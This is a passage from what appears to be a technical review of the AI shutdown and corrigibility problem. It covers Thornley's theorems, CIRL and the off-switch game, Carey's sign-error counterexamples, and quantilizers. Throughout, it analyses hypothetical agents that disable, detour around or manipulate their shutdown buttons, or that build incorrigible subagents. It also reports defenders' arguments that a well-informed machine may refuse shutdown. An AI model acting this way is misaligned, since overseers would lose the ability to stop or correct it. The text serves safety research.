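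An agent with all three properties never leaves the human below the baseline on average. The proof that causal indifference achieves this assumes that an obedient policy exists and that the policies causal indifference selects already ensure vigilance and caution, which is most of what a designer wants to know. Vigilance must also be certain. If there is any chance that the human fails to ask for shutdown when they should, the expected loss is arbitrarily large for some human utility functions.

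Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that pursues any goal with obedience, vigilance and caution as hard constraints. If some policy satisfies the constraints, the guarantee follows directly from the definition. But vigilance and caution depend on what is actually good for the human. If a builder could specify that, they could have the agent maximise it and would have much less need for shutdown instructions.

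### Thornley's three theorems

The results so far concern particular designs. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about any agent whose preferences between lotteries meet certain conditions, whether or not it maximises expected utility. A lottery is a set of possible futures with the probabilities the agent assigns to them.

In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. These actions change only the chance of a press. There are six conditions:

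1. **Option Set Independence:** the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is on offer.
2. **Backward Induction:** the agent predicts what it will choose or get at the next step, and uses this to work out what each action leads to now.
3. **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:** the agent doesn't care whether it tried to influence the button, only about what else happens.
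4. **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:** if the agent is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind if probability moves from one to the other.
5. **Transitivity:** if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z. (To weakly prefer X to Y is to rank it at least as high.)
6. **Better Chances:** the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

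Such an agent reliably tries to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one to what it expects with one, and reliably tries to cause a press if it has the opposite preference. It does so because all three actions offer the same two prospects with different probabilities, and the agent picks the action that makes its preferred prospect most likely.

This result does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the second theorem suggests that useful agents will rarely lack such a preference. The theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and **Completeness**, the last of which means that, for any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. If a complete agent has no preference between X and Y, it must be exactly indifferent, so any improvement to X makes it prefer the improved X to Y.

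Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It may run for a short or a long time and find between 0 and 5 facts, and for any running time it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Each short run can be as good as at most one long run, so the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, so it has a reason to influence the shutdown button.

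The third theorem shows that a patient agent can be willing to influence the button even when doing so takes time or energy. It keeps the three conditions of the second theorem and adds that the agent is indifferent between futures with the same utility at every step and a press at the same time. Suppose the fact-finder is patient enough to prefer 101 facts at step 2 to 50 facts at step 1. Suppose also that, once it has its 50 facts, it doesn't care whether it shuts down immediately or runs for one more step and finds nothing. It will then give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at step 2 and find 101 facts instead. Whenever an agent would accept a loss now for a larger gain later, it would also accept a loss now either to prevent a later press or to cause one. More patient agents will accept larger losses.

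Thornley concludes that designers can be sure an agent won't manipulate its shutdown button only if they are sure it violates at least one of the conditions. Most of the conditions are unattractive ones to violate. An agent that violates Backward Induction doesn't think even one step ahead, and an impatient agent is less useful.

Training the agent to dislike tampering would violate the third condition, but Thornley doubts designers could be confident in the result. An agent that has learned not to block the shutdown button might still build a decoy, make threats, or talk people out of pressing the real button. Even an agent with a general aversion to tampering might do it if it found an unusually good opportunity.

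*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) addresses the worry about strength with non-Archimedean utilities, under which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another, so no opportunity could outweigh obeying the shutdown button. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also ranks its safety goals strictly above the task. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study, notes that a strict ranking works only if the surrounding infrastructure can handle the system stopping. An agent with a strict ranking might also do the endless checking that Soares and colleagues worried about.

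Thorstad accepts most of Thornley's conditions for the sake of argument, but doubts that the theorems support fears of catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog would rather eat it, but its preference changes once its owner has made a request. This is a fair point about obedience, but Thornley's first theorem is about what an agent does before anyone makes a request. A dog that always drops things when asked may still learn to eat them where its owner can't see.

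### Giving up complete preferences

Thornley's own proposal is to violate Completeness. The fact-finder would still prefer 5 facts to 4 when both runs are short or both are long, but it would have no preference between any short run and any long one. This differs from indifference, where one extra fact in either run would make the agent prefer that run. The fact-finder has no preference between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 4, and still has none if the long run yields 5. It therefore has no reason to use resources to make its run longer or shorter. Researchers have since trained agents to have preferences of this kind.

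One objection is that incomplete preferences can lead an agent into bad trades. The fact-finder might swap a long run with 5 facts for a short run with 3, since it has no preference between them, and then swap that for a long run with 4, which is worse than what it started with. The agent can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Critics reply that an agent with this rule is just a utility maximiser whose utility depends on its whole history. But any behaviour fits that description if the utility function is complicated enough. The important question for shutdown is whether the agent would give something up to change how long it runs.

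Subagents are harder to deal with. An agent that doesn't care when it stops may still build a subagent that does, because such a subagent may be easier to write. The agent would have no particular reason to resist an instruction to build only corrigible subagents, but somebody would have to give that instruction and specify it correctly.

Hudson (2025) raises a different problem in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describing the agent as one that decides as though it could not affect how long it runs. Its choices may therefore depend heavily on very unlikely events. Suppose it gives equal weight to a short run and a long one, although the long run has only a 1% chance. Plan A finds 10 facts either way, while Plan B finds none in a short run and 30 in a long one. Plan B finds 0.3 facts on average, but the agent values it as if it found 15 and chooses it over Plan A.

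Hudson adds that the agent may even behave incorrigibly, and the coin example from the 2015 paper shows how this could happen. Suppose heads is worth 10 if the run is long and 2 if it is short, and tails is worth nothing.

- Watch the coin: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3
- Build an arm that presses the button on tails: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

If the agent uses ordinary conditional expectations, it builds the arm, because with the arm in place, every long run is one in which the coin landed heads. To avoid this, the proposal would need some form of causal reasoning.

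Thorstad argues that these technical fixes for shutdown impose a high "safety tax" by making models perform worse, and that developers should find out how common shutdown resistance is before adopting them.

### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Hudson claims to avoid that tax with a method that turns almost any goal into a corrigible one. It has four steps:

1. Make the agent care only about its immediate reward, and set the reward for each action to the total future value of that action under the original goal.
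2. Let the agent reject any shutdown or change of goal for free, as part of whatever action it takes.
3. Whether the agent accepts or rejects, reward it with the value it would expect if it rejected.
4. Add a small bonus, δ, for accepting.

For the parcel robot, whose operator has a 10% chance of pressing the button, the values are as follows.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
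| Leave the button alone and reject shutdown | 100 | 100 |
| Leave the button alone and accept shutdown | 90 | 100 + δ |
| Disable the button and reject shutdown | 98 | 98 |
| Disable the button and accept shutdown | 98 | 98 + δ |

Once the robot can reject a shutdown without penalty, it has no reason to give up two parcels to disable the button. The bonus then makes it accept the shutdown. The robot still plans ahead, because its immediate reward includes a forecast of later deliveries. Thornley's theorems don't apply to it because it ranks its actions by what would happen if it refused to stop, even though it doesn't expect to refuse.

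This also solves the coin problem. If the robot rejects every shutdown, a press on tails does not turn tails into heads, so the arm adds no value. It does not solve the machinery problem, because in the imagined future without shutdowns, machines that ignore the button are still worth 101, against 100 for those that don't. Hudson therefore adds a penalty for any action that creates an incorrigible agent, and lets the original agent reject updates to every agent descended from it. The proof assumes that designers know exactly which actions create incorrigible agents. If the penalty lowers the agent's expected utility, the agent also has an incentive to find an action that creates an incorrigible agent but is technically not on the designers' list.

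The main theorem also assumes that the original goal does not value preventing updates for its own sake. The claim that performance does not suffer requires the world to respond to the agent in the same way whatever its goal is, except that the chance of the goal staying in place may differ. Designers also have to ensure that the agent loses utility by disrupting the update signal, since the transformation gives it no reason to avoid blocking the signal when it would lose nothing by doing so.

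Hudson tested the method in two small grid worlds. In the first, an agent on its way to a target could disable both proper and improper shutdown signals, and was supposed to disable only the improper ones. Agents trained with the transformation usually did so, while agents trained with the alternatives, including a large bonus for accepting shutdown, almost never did. In the second, agents picked fruit and could receive an update that changed which fruit they should pick. The transformation again came closest to the intended behaviour, although a large bonus also worked well.

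The transformation covers only obedience, one of the three parts of shutdown instructability. Hudson leaves the other two, vigilance and caution, dependent on the agent's original goal, so an agent whose goal rewards manipulation may still manipulate its operator.

Proposals have continued to appear in 2026. *The Law of Stop* discusses Vincent Conitzer's proposal to build an agent whose primary goal is to be switched off. Like Goldstein's shutdown-seeking AI, the proposal accepts the outcome in Thornley's first theorem where the agent tries to cause the shutdown button to be pressed. *The Law of Stop* itself concludes that regulators should rely on permissions and external controls that work without the agent's cooperation. *ShutdownMod* (2026), an October paper on testing whether models accept shutdown, lists interruptibility, time-limited objectives and Thornley's kind of preferences among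 the proposed ways to remove or counteract the incentive to resist shutdown.

### Holtman's case that indifference works

Koen Holtman, who wrote *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, thinks the technical problem is mostly solved. In Holtman's view, the 2015 paper shows only that one approach fails, but it started a myth that corrigibility is extremely hard. Holtman argues that Soares and colleagues went wrong by using a conditional probability where they needed a causal counterfactual. Holtman's later papers, including *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, construct agents that choose actions by their consequences in a suitably chosen imaginary world. Holtman expects building future systems this way to add little to their cost.

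Holtman is right that the 2015 paper contains no impossibility proof, and the coin and machinery calculations support the diagnosis. But Taylor's bomb and the manipulated operator are also problems for causal indifference. The constructions also assume that designers can write down an agent's utility function and planning method, and critics argue that the hard part is getting a training process to produce such an agent. Holtman accepts that people can only speculate about how difficult that will be until an artificial general intelligence exists.

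### What a class-wide theorem adds

The coin and arm counterexamples refute one utility function, and a designer can respond by writing another. Fixed weights, stable actions and causal indifference were all such responses, and each ran into a new problem. Thornley's theorems make this search more systematic. A useful agent that doesn't try to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions, so a designer can ask of each condition whether an agent could be trained to violate it and whether the violation would keep the agent safe. Thornley found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes.

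Violating a theorem's condition doesn't by itself stop an agent from interfering with the shutdown button. Thornley notes that agents with Armstrong's correction violate Option Set Independence, yet an agent with the 2015 version still builds the arm. The first theorem doesn't apply to the arm, because it covers only actions that change nothing but the chance of a press, and the arm ties the press to the coin. A design that escapes all three theorems could still fail in the coin example, so designers need to check both the theorems and the example.

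## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning when the reward model is wrong

The designs so far give an agent a complete utility function and then try to make it indifferent to its shutdown button. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the machine's goal is to do what its human wants, but it is uncertain exactly what that is and treats the human's behaviour as evidence. Pressing the off switch is part of that evidence, so the machine may have a reason to keep the switch working.

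### The game

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, assuming they behave more or less optimally. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two problems with using it for alignment. A robot that watches people in the morning might learn to want coffee for itself, instead of wanting its owner to have it. People who do a task efficiently are also often poor teachers. For example, someone who makes a quick cup of coffee doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is.

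In a CIRL game, the human and the machine both see the state of the world and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward. The reward depends on the state, on both actions, and on a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human sees θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates those probabilities as it watches the human.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would learn only that θ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the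 human instead makes one of each, and the robot reads this as a weak preference, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.04 on the first move, but the robot's move is worth 3.2 more. Teaching and learning need no separate rewards because both follow from the shared reward.

### Why an uncertain machine keeps its off switch

The same researchers applied CIRL to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The machine is considering an action worth U to the human, who knows U. The machine has only a probability distribution over it. It has three options:

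- Act without asking, for example by disabling the off switch first. This is worth U.
- Propose the action and wait. The human either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the machine off, which is worth 0.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.

A rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting is worth U or 0, whichever is larger. That is never less than U and never less than 0. The averages must follow the same order:

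E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is therefore at least as good as the other two options. It beats acting by the average loss the human prevents, and switching off by the average gain the human allows. If the machine assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U, both differences are above zero and waiting is strictly best.

Suppose the action is worth +2 with probability 0.9 and −3 with probability 0.1.

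- Act: 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5
- Wait: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8
- Switch off: 0

The machine waits, even though it is fairly confident that the action is good. The extra 0.3 is the value of the information in the human's decision. Utility indifference could at best produce a machine with no preference about its switch, whereas this machine gains by leaving the switch under human control and has no reason to press it.

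The gain from waiting depends on the human's decision being informative. If lightning were equally likely to trip the switch whatever the action was worth, waiting would only add a chance of losing the 1.5. When a human makes mistakes, their decision is less informative than a rational human's but more informative than lightning. Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad.

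- Wait: 0.9 × (1 − e) × 2 − 0.1 × e × 3 = 1.8 − 2.1e

This falls below 1.5 when e is above 1/7, so a machine that estimates the human will err more than one time in seven does better to disable the switch and act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this reasonable in some cases. For example, an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

They also analyse a more realistic human, who errs less often when more is at stake. If the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

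Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′ is its slope, which measures how strongly the human's choices respond to U. A correction is a decision that overrules the machine's best guess. The second term is what the machine would lose if corrections came at random. The machine defers only if the first term outweighs the second, which requires the machine to be uncertain enough and the human to be reliable enough.

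Making the machine as uncertain as possible doesn't fix this. In simulations, a machine that was more uncertain than the evidence justified deferred more but produced less value, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warned that the human in their setup is the machine's only source of information about U. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, get the information elsewhere, and then decide whether to act. They left this, and the effects of a wrong model, to later work.

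### Disobedience and missing features

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied wrong models in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. In their setting, the human gives an order at every step and the machine decides whether to follow it. They prove that a machine with a correct model, acting on its average estimate of what the human wants, does at least as well on average as a machine that always obeys, and better if the human makes mistakes. In the long run it follows an order only when that order is the best one available, so being more useful sometimes requires disobeying.

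Milli and colleagues simulated machines that score each action on a list of features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of those scores. When the list lacked some of the features the human cared about, the machines obeyed too rarely and could do worse than a machine that always obeyed. When the list also included irrelevant features, they obeyed more often than they would have with the correct list, and still did better than a machine that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

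A small example shows how a poor model leads to disobedience. Three actions score −1, 0 and 1 on every feature. The third action is best if the sum of the feature weights is positive, and the first is best if the sum is negative. No weights make the middle action better than both others. A human who orders the middle action may have a good reason that the features leave out, but the machine can only treat the order as a mistake.

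Milli and colleagues built a test for missing features on the idea that a machine that fits its weights to a single order should nearly always agree with that order. Their machine obeyed the first ten orders and checked, for each one, whether it would have followed that order if it had seen no others. If it disagreed too often, it obeyed every later order. In the simulations, this machine did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

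### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) adds a programming error to the game. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human sees it. The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. With probability 0.1, the programmers have typed a plus instead of a minus, so the machine evaluates the risky action as 2 + 52θ. The machine does not account for the possibility that its formula is wrong.

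| | Safe action | Risky action if θ = 0 | Risky action if θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real value | 1 | 2 | −50 |
| Value according to the faulty formula | 1 | 2 | 54 |

The faulty machine always takes the risky action. In 5% of games the formula is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. That contributes −2.5 to the average. Nothing in the game is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of games can add at most 1.9, and the average is negative whatever the human does. If the human gives perfect orders, it comes to

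0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

The faulty machine has the recommended uncertainty about θ, but it ranks the risky action first for both values of θ, so nothing the human reveals about θ can change its choice. The off-switch theorem assumes that the machine's probabilities for U are correct, and it guarantees a strict gain from waiting only if the machine assigns some probability to negative values of U. The faulty machine assigns all its probability to U = 2 and U = 54, so this guarantee does not apply.

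Carey then tries a series of patches.

The first is a shutdown button. The risky action now leads to a state in which the human can order the machine to shut down. Shutting down is worth 0, but the faulty machine expects at least 2 from continuing, so it ignores the order and the average stays negative.

The second patch hard-codes obedience, so the machine always shuts down when ordered to, whatever it calculates. This works because the human can order the safe action, and then order a shutdown if the machine has taken the risky one anyway. A working machine yields 1 and a faulty one yields 0, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

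But suppose the machine can reach the risky outcome by a route that avoids the button. It knows that it will obey a shutdown order and that the human occasionally gives orders at random, so it can reliably avoid a shutdown only by staying out of the state with the button. The faulty machine takes that route, the human again loses 50 in 5% of games, and the average is negative.

Designers could give the machine a large reward for shutting down. The faulty machine would then go to the button and shut down, but so would the working machine, because it gets the same reward. Neither would produce anything, so the game would be worth 0.

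Finally, Carey tries utility indifference. On reaching the button, the machine receives as much utility for shutting down as it would expect for carrying on. It still takes the detour if it gains any utility by doing so, but if it loses any, it goes to the button and the human can shut it down. Carey suggests that a machine might find a use for the hardware in its own shutdown button, and even a tiny gain from this would be enough to make it take the detour. This is the same as the construction machinery problem, except that the useful hardware is part of the machine itself.

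Another version of indifference would keep the machine exactly indifferent between being shut down and staying on, but then its utility function often doesn't determine what it does. The human could break the ties, but the machine would face a tie whenever shutdown was possible, so the human would make all of its decisions in those situations.

### How much the games prove

Carey chose the numbers to make the average payoff negative. With perfect orders, the 95% of games without a disaster contribute 1.45 to the average, so it would stay positive if the loss in the other 5% were below 29. The games are counterexamples to the idea that uncertainty about human preferences makes a machine accept correction in general, because they show that uncertainty helps only if it covers whatever the machine has wrong. They don't estimate how often real programmers make such mistakes or how much harm they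 would do.

A sign error is the simplest case. Carey notes that a wrong prior (the probabilities the machine starts with) would do the same damage, and that a wrong discount rate could cause related problems. A wrong model of how people behave is harder to avoid. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) examine the three standard models of how behaviour reflects preferences. One assumes that people act optimally, and the other two allow for randomness in different ways. All three are misspecified because the real relationship is much more complicated. Skalse and Abate work out exactly how far a person's behaviour can depart from each model before the machine draws wrong conclusions about the reward. Some departures are harmless. For example, Milli and colleagues had already found that a machine that picks the weights that best fit the human's orders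 behaves the same even if it misjudges how error-prone the human is.

The test for missing features doesn't solve the problem either. Carey describes a machine whose world model treats a good action and a bad action as the same action. During the trial period, the human always orders the good one, and the machine predicts this perfectly because it can't distinguish the two. It passes the test and then always performs the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the machine will permanently ignore shutdown orders.

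Carey concludes that a shutdown button should rely on as few assumptions as possible. It should be a small module, simple enough for programmers to verify rigorously, that watches for shutdown commands and can override everything else. The rest of the machine should have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it, even if the reward function, the prior or the list of actions is wrong. Carey thinks such a system could probably be described within CIRL. However, the hard-coded button was already such a module, and it failed because the machine had a reason to avoid it. Utility indifference also ran into the problem of supplying the right incentives. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Carey's work, accordingly argues that a machine that learns its utility function still needs additional safeguards.

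### One round, a rational human and free feedback

Carey's counterexample introduces an error into the robot. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) instead change the game, relaxing three assumptions of the original theorem without introducing an error into the robot.

The first is that the game lasts one round. Suppose it lasts 100 rounds and the machine can do A, which is worth −1 each time, or B, which is worth 2. The machine doesn't know either value. It proposes A, and the human tells it to shut down. In a one-round game it would obey, because it has learned that A is worse than doing nothing. With 99 rounds left, B might still be worth doing, so it stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes B in the next. If the human accepts, the pair earn 99 × 2 = 198, whereas they would have earned nothing after a shutdown. To restore obedience, Freedman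 and Gleave give the human a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal without shutting the machine down. A human who says "shut down" when "wait" was available must think that the machine has nothing useful left to do, so the machine has no reason to stay on.

The second assumption is that the human is rational. Over many rounds the machine proposes long conditional plans, which people find harder to judge than single actions. The more mistakes it expects from the human, the more often it will override a shutdown order. Freedman and Gleave suggest asking the human only about small, simple actions. A commenter doubted that this is safe, because sending one bit over an internet connection is a very simple action, yet a person who approves the bits one by one can't tell what they will do when they arrive. Freedman shared the concern and added that nobody knows how to choose the right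 size of action in general.

The third is that giving feedback doesn't burden the human. A household robot that asks for permission before touching each mug and cushion would be safe and nearly useless. In the earlier example, asking was worth 0.3, so a machine that values the human's time will act without asking if the burden of answering exceeds 0.3. Freedman and Gleave don't propose a fix and aren't sure one is needed. Such a machine still shuts down when someone tells it to, and most people would prefer it to one that asks constantly.

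A machine that disobeys in the 100-round game pauses and looks for more information instead of carrying out the plan the human has just rejected. Freedman and Gleave take some comfort from this and propose treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. This is reasonable for machines whose models are right, but Carey's faulty machine carries out exactly the plan the human tried to stop. A designer can't tell from the theory which kind of machine they have built.

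### Fully updated deference

Even a machine with no errors defers to people only while it has something to learn from them. A machine that is unsure what people want can let them correct it, but it can also study them until it knows, and after that it learns nothing new from their corrections. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at MIRI call this the problem of fully updated deference.

In the example with outcomes of +2 and −3, the machine deferred as long as the human erred less than one time in seven. If it learns more and the probability of the bad outcome falls from 10% to 1%, it defers only if the human errs less than about one time in 67. At 0.1%, the limit is about one in 667. The human is as reliable as before, but the machine gains less by deferring, and at some point it starts to overrule them. If it is completely certain of U, it is willing to wait only if the human never errs, and even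 then it gains nothing by waiting.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection with a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. In the story, Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI built the machine to be uncertain about human preferences, and it is unsure which colour people like. It may ask them or watch what they buy, but every goal it considers possible involves paperclips, so nothing it learns will make it stop. As with the sign error, the machine is uncertain about the wrong thing. A forum post, *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, adds that learning what people want is the easy step, because even a thoroughly misaligned machine would do it for its own purposes.

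Defenders of CIRL reply that a machine that has really learned what people want should sometimes refuse to be switched off, just as caring parents don't do whatever a toddler demands in a tantrum. Some defenders also regard CIRL as a precise statement of the alignment problem that leaves open how to build a machine that plays the game well.

Gleave thinks that a machine that has learned a person's preferences perfectly may be fine to refuse to defer, but that Carey's objection applies if the machine's model is wrong. For example, a machine certain that someone loves vanilla ice cream will discount their request for chocolate, and may attribute it to a bias against admitting to plain tastes. Gleave also points out that any method can fail if its builders implement it wrongly, which is why Carey's paper did not lead people to abandon CIRL. As far as Gleave knows, the inventors of CIRL never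 thought it would keep a machine corrigible under the errors that Carey introduced.

Every method can fail, but methods differ in which errors they can tolerate. In Carey's game without a detour, the hard-coded button protects the human from the sign error, but CIRL does not. People want an off switch mainly for occasions when something else has gone wrong. If a machine allows people to switch it off because of its model of what they want, a fault in that model can disable the switch when someone needs it.

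Designers could try to include every possible error in the machine's uncertainty. A commenter on Freedman and Gleave's post lists standard techniques, such as giving the machine many different models to choose between. Carey answers that reasoning over all possible worlds and all possible values is intractable, so designers will have to rely on approximations, and any error the approximations leave out can produce the same failure.

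### A machine that knows things the human doesn't

The original game also assumes that the human knows at least as much about the action as the machine does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its version, the human is perfectly rational, the two players share a goal and the machine's model is correct, but each player sees only part of the situation.

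In one example, the machine has code that will delete files from the human's computer. Only the human knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the machine knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

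If the machine always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so the human agrees, and the average over both versions is 1. The pair do better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Then a human on version 1.0 who is asked knows the code would crash the computer and refuses. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 7/4, and no other pair of strategies does as well.

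Giving the human more information, or letting the machine send them a short message beforehand, can make the machine defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the machine always asks. When the human can see the full number, the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the machine runs one of the two types of code without asking. Always asking is reliably optimal only if the human knows everything the machine knows or the machine can tell them all of it.

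In the file example, the machine bypasses the human for the human's own benefit, so it is hard to call this a failure of CIRL on its own terms. But it is a problem for anyone who wants the off switch to protect against errors. A highly capable machine will often have information its human lacks, and the theory then no longer implies that the machine should wait.

### Nayebi's separate scores

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* responds to these results by rewarding deference directly. The machine has five separate scores:

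1. Deference: +1 for waiting for the human, −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off.
2. Preserving access to the off switch.
3. Truthfulness.
4. Avoiding side effects and irreversible changes.
5. The task itself.

The machine maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights so far apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss of deference. It therefore waits regardless of what it knows or how unreliable the human is, which removes the file-deletion problem. The 2025 version of the paper presents this as the first implementable framework for corrigibility, and the version published in February 2026 presents it as the first complete formal solution in the off-switch game.

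The design does protect against Carey's original error. If the task has a weight of 1, a weight of 240 on deference, with suitable weights on the other scores, meets Nayebi's conditions. Waiting then earns +240 and acting without permission earns −240. The machine therefore waits, even though its faulty formula assigns 54 to the risky action, and the human sees the proposal and stops it.

In Nayebi's game, the machine stops because the rules turn it off if either player chooses "off". In Carey's first game with a button, the machine received the order and ignored it. Nayebi's rules make this impossible, as hard-coding did. The set-up also makes subagents corrigible, since any agent the machine creates inherits its five scores.

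If the sign error is in the deference score, so that the machine earns 240 for acting without permission, it will disable its off switch, and it has a stronger incentive to do so than Carey's machine had. Nayebi proves a version of the theorem for imperfectly learned scores, in which the probability of failure is at most a constant times the size of the errors. For this sign error the bound is above 4, which is uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1.

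The bound also depends on the largest error in any situation, although the abstract describes it in terms of mean squared error, which is an average. A score that is wrong by 100 in one situation out of a million, and right in all the others, has a mean squared error of only 0.01. Making the average small through training therefore can't show that no such situation exists.

The theorem for many steps has a further condition that nearly rules out planning. It requires three safety margins to exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is the largest total score possible in one step and γ is the discount factor, the weight that the machine gives to a reward one step later. One of these margins can't exceed the weight on side effects, which is the smallest of the four safety weights, and B is more than four times that weight. So 2γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1/4, and γ must therefore be less than 1/9. A reward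 two steps away then counts for less than 1/81 of an immediate one. According to Thornley's third theorem, patient agents are the ones willing to accept a loss to influence their shutdown button, and this guarantee doesn't cover them.

A machine that earns its highest-priority reward by waiting for permission is also impractical, because it will ask before every action, like the household robot with the mugs.

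In the 2025 version, Nayebi suggests how to measure each score in a language model, such as testing truthfulness with sets of factual questions, and describes the remaining work as the ordinary machine-learning problem of estimating the scores well. The 2026 version is more cautious and says the results are not a turn-key solution for current language models. The design still improves on plain CIRL. Carey wanted shutdown to depend on a small part of the system instead of the whole reward function, and in Nayebi's design errors in the task reward no longer affect shutdown. But Carey also wanted programmers to be able to verify that small part, and a deference score learned from data is much harder to verify than a few lines of code.

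### What the episode taught about method

Carey tested the off-switch theorem's assumption that the reward formula is correct, and found no mistake in the proof itself. The test adds an error in the formula to the game as a random event, with a probability of 0.1 and a penalty. Whether the assumption is realistic can then be calculated, and the same game can be used to test each proposed patch. This method also applies to newer proposals. Nayebi's theorem still holds when the task reward is wrong, so the next step is to test it with an error in the deference score.

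Freedman and Gleave's approach is a useful complement. Each time they broke the result, they looked for the smallest change that would restore it, and so learned what role the assumption had played in it. They found, for example, that the one-round assumption had made it hard to see that the human could not reject a proposal without ending the game.

A critic of a last-resort safety mechanism should also ask which parts of the system must work for the mechanism to work. In the off-switch game, these include the prior, the reward formula, the model of human error and the list of possible actions. A fault in any of them is also a likely reason for wanting to press the switch.

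## Quantilizers and the limits of their cost bound

CIRL protects people only to the extent that the machine's model of their wishes is right. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, assumed that the objective is wrong somewhere and proposed limiting how hard the agent optimises it. MIRI's announcement of Taylor's paper gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market. A maximiser might crash the market in the process, because its utility function gives no weight to a crash.

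### Sampling from the top of the list

A quantilizer needs a proxy, a number q between 0 and 1, and a base distribution over actions, usually weighted by how likely a person is to take each one. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected proxy utility, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and picks an action at random from that fraction. With q = 1, it copies the base distribution. As q shrinks towards 0, it turns into a maximiser over the actions that people might take.

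In this example, a delivery robot chooses among four routes, and the proxy is the number of parcels delivered. The designers forgot to count danger to pedestrians, which the last column gives in units of parcels.

| Route | Share of human drivers | Parcels | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual roads | 60% | 80 | 0 |
| Back streets | 30% | 90 | 0 |
| Ring road | 9.9% | 100 | 0 |
| Across the park | 0.1% | 120 | 1,000 |

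A maximiser always drives across the park. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps the top tenth of the distribution, which consists of the park (0.1%) and the ring road (9.9%). It therefore drives across the park 1% of the time, which is ten times as often as people do and a hundredth as often as the maximiser.

### The bound

Write γ(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards some actions and scales up the rest by 1/q, except that it may keep only part of an action that straddles the cut. Therefore, for every action,

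Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Now let c(a) be any hidden cost that is never negative. Its expected value under the quantilizer is

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ γ(a) × c(a)/q = (expected cost under γ)/q

If one human action in a million leads to a certain harm, at most one in 100,000 actions by a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will lead to it. With q = 0.01, the limit is one in 10,000. The designers don't have to know what the harm is, or even that it exists. This bound is attractive in cases like Carey's sign error, because a faulty formula can put the wrong actions at the top of the list but can't make any of them more than 1/q times as common as it is among people.

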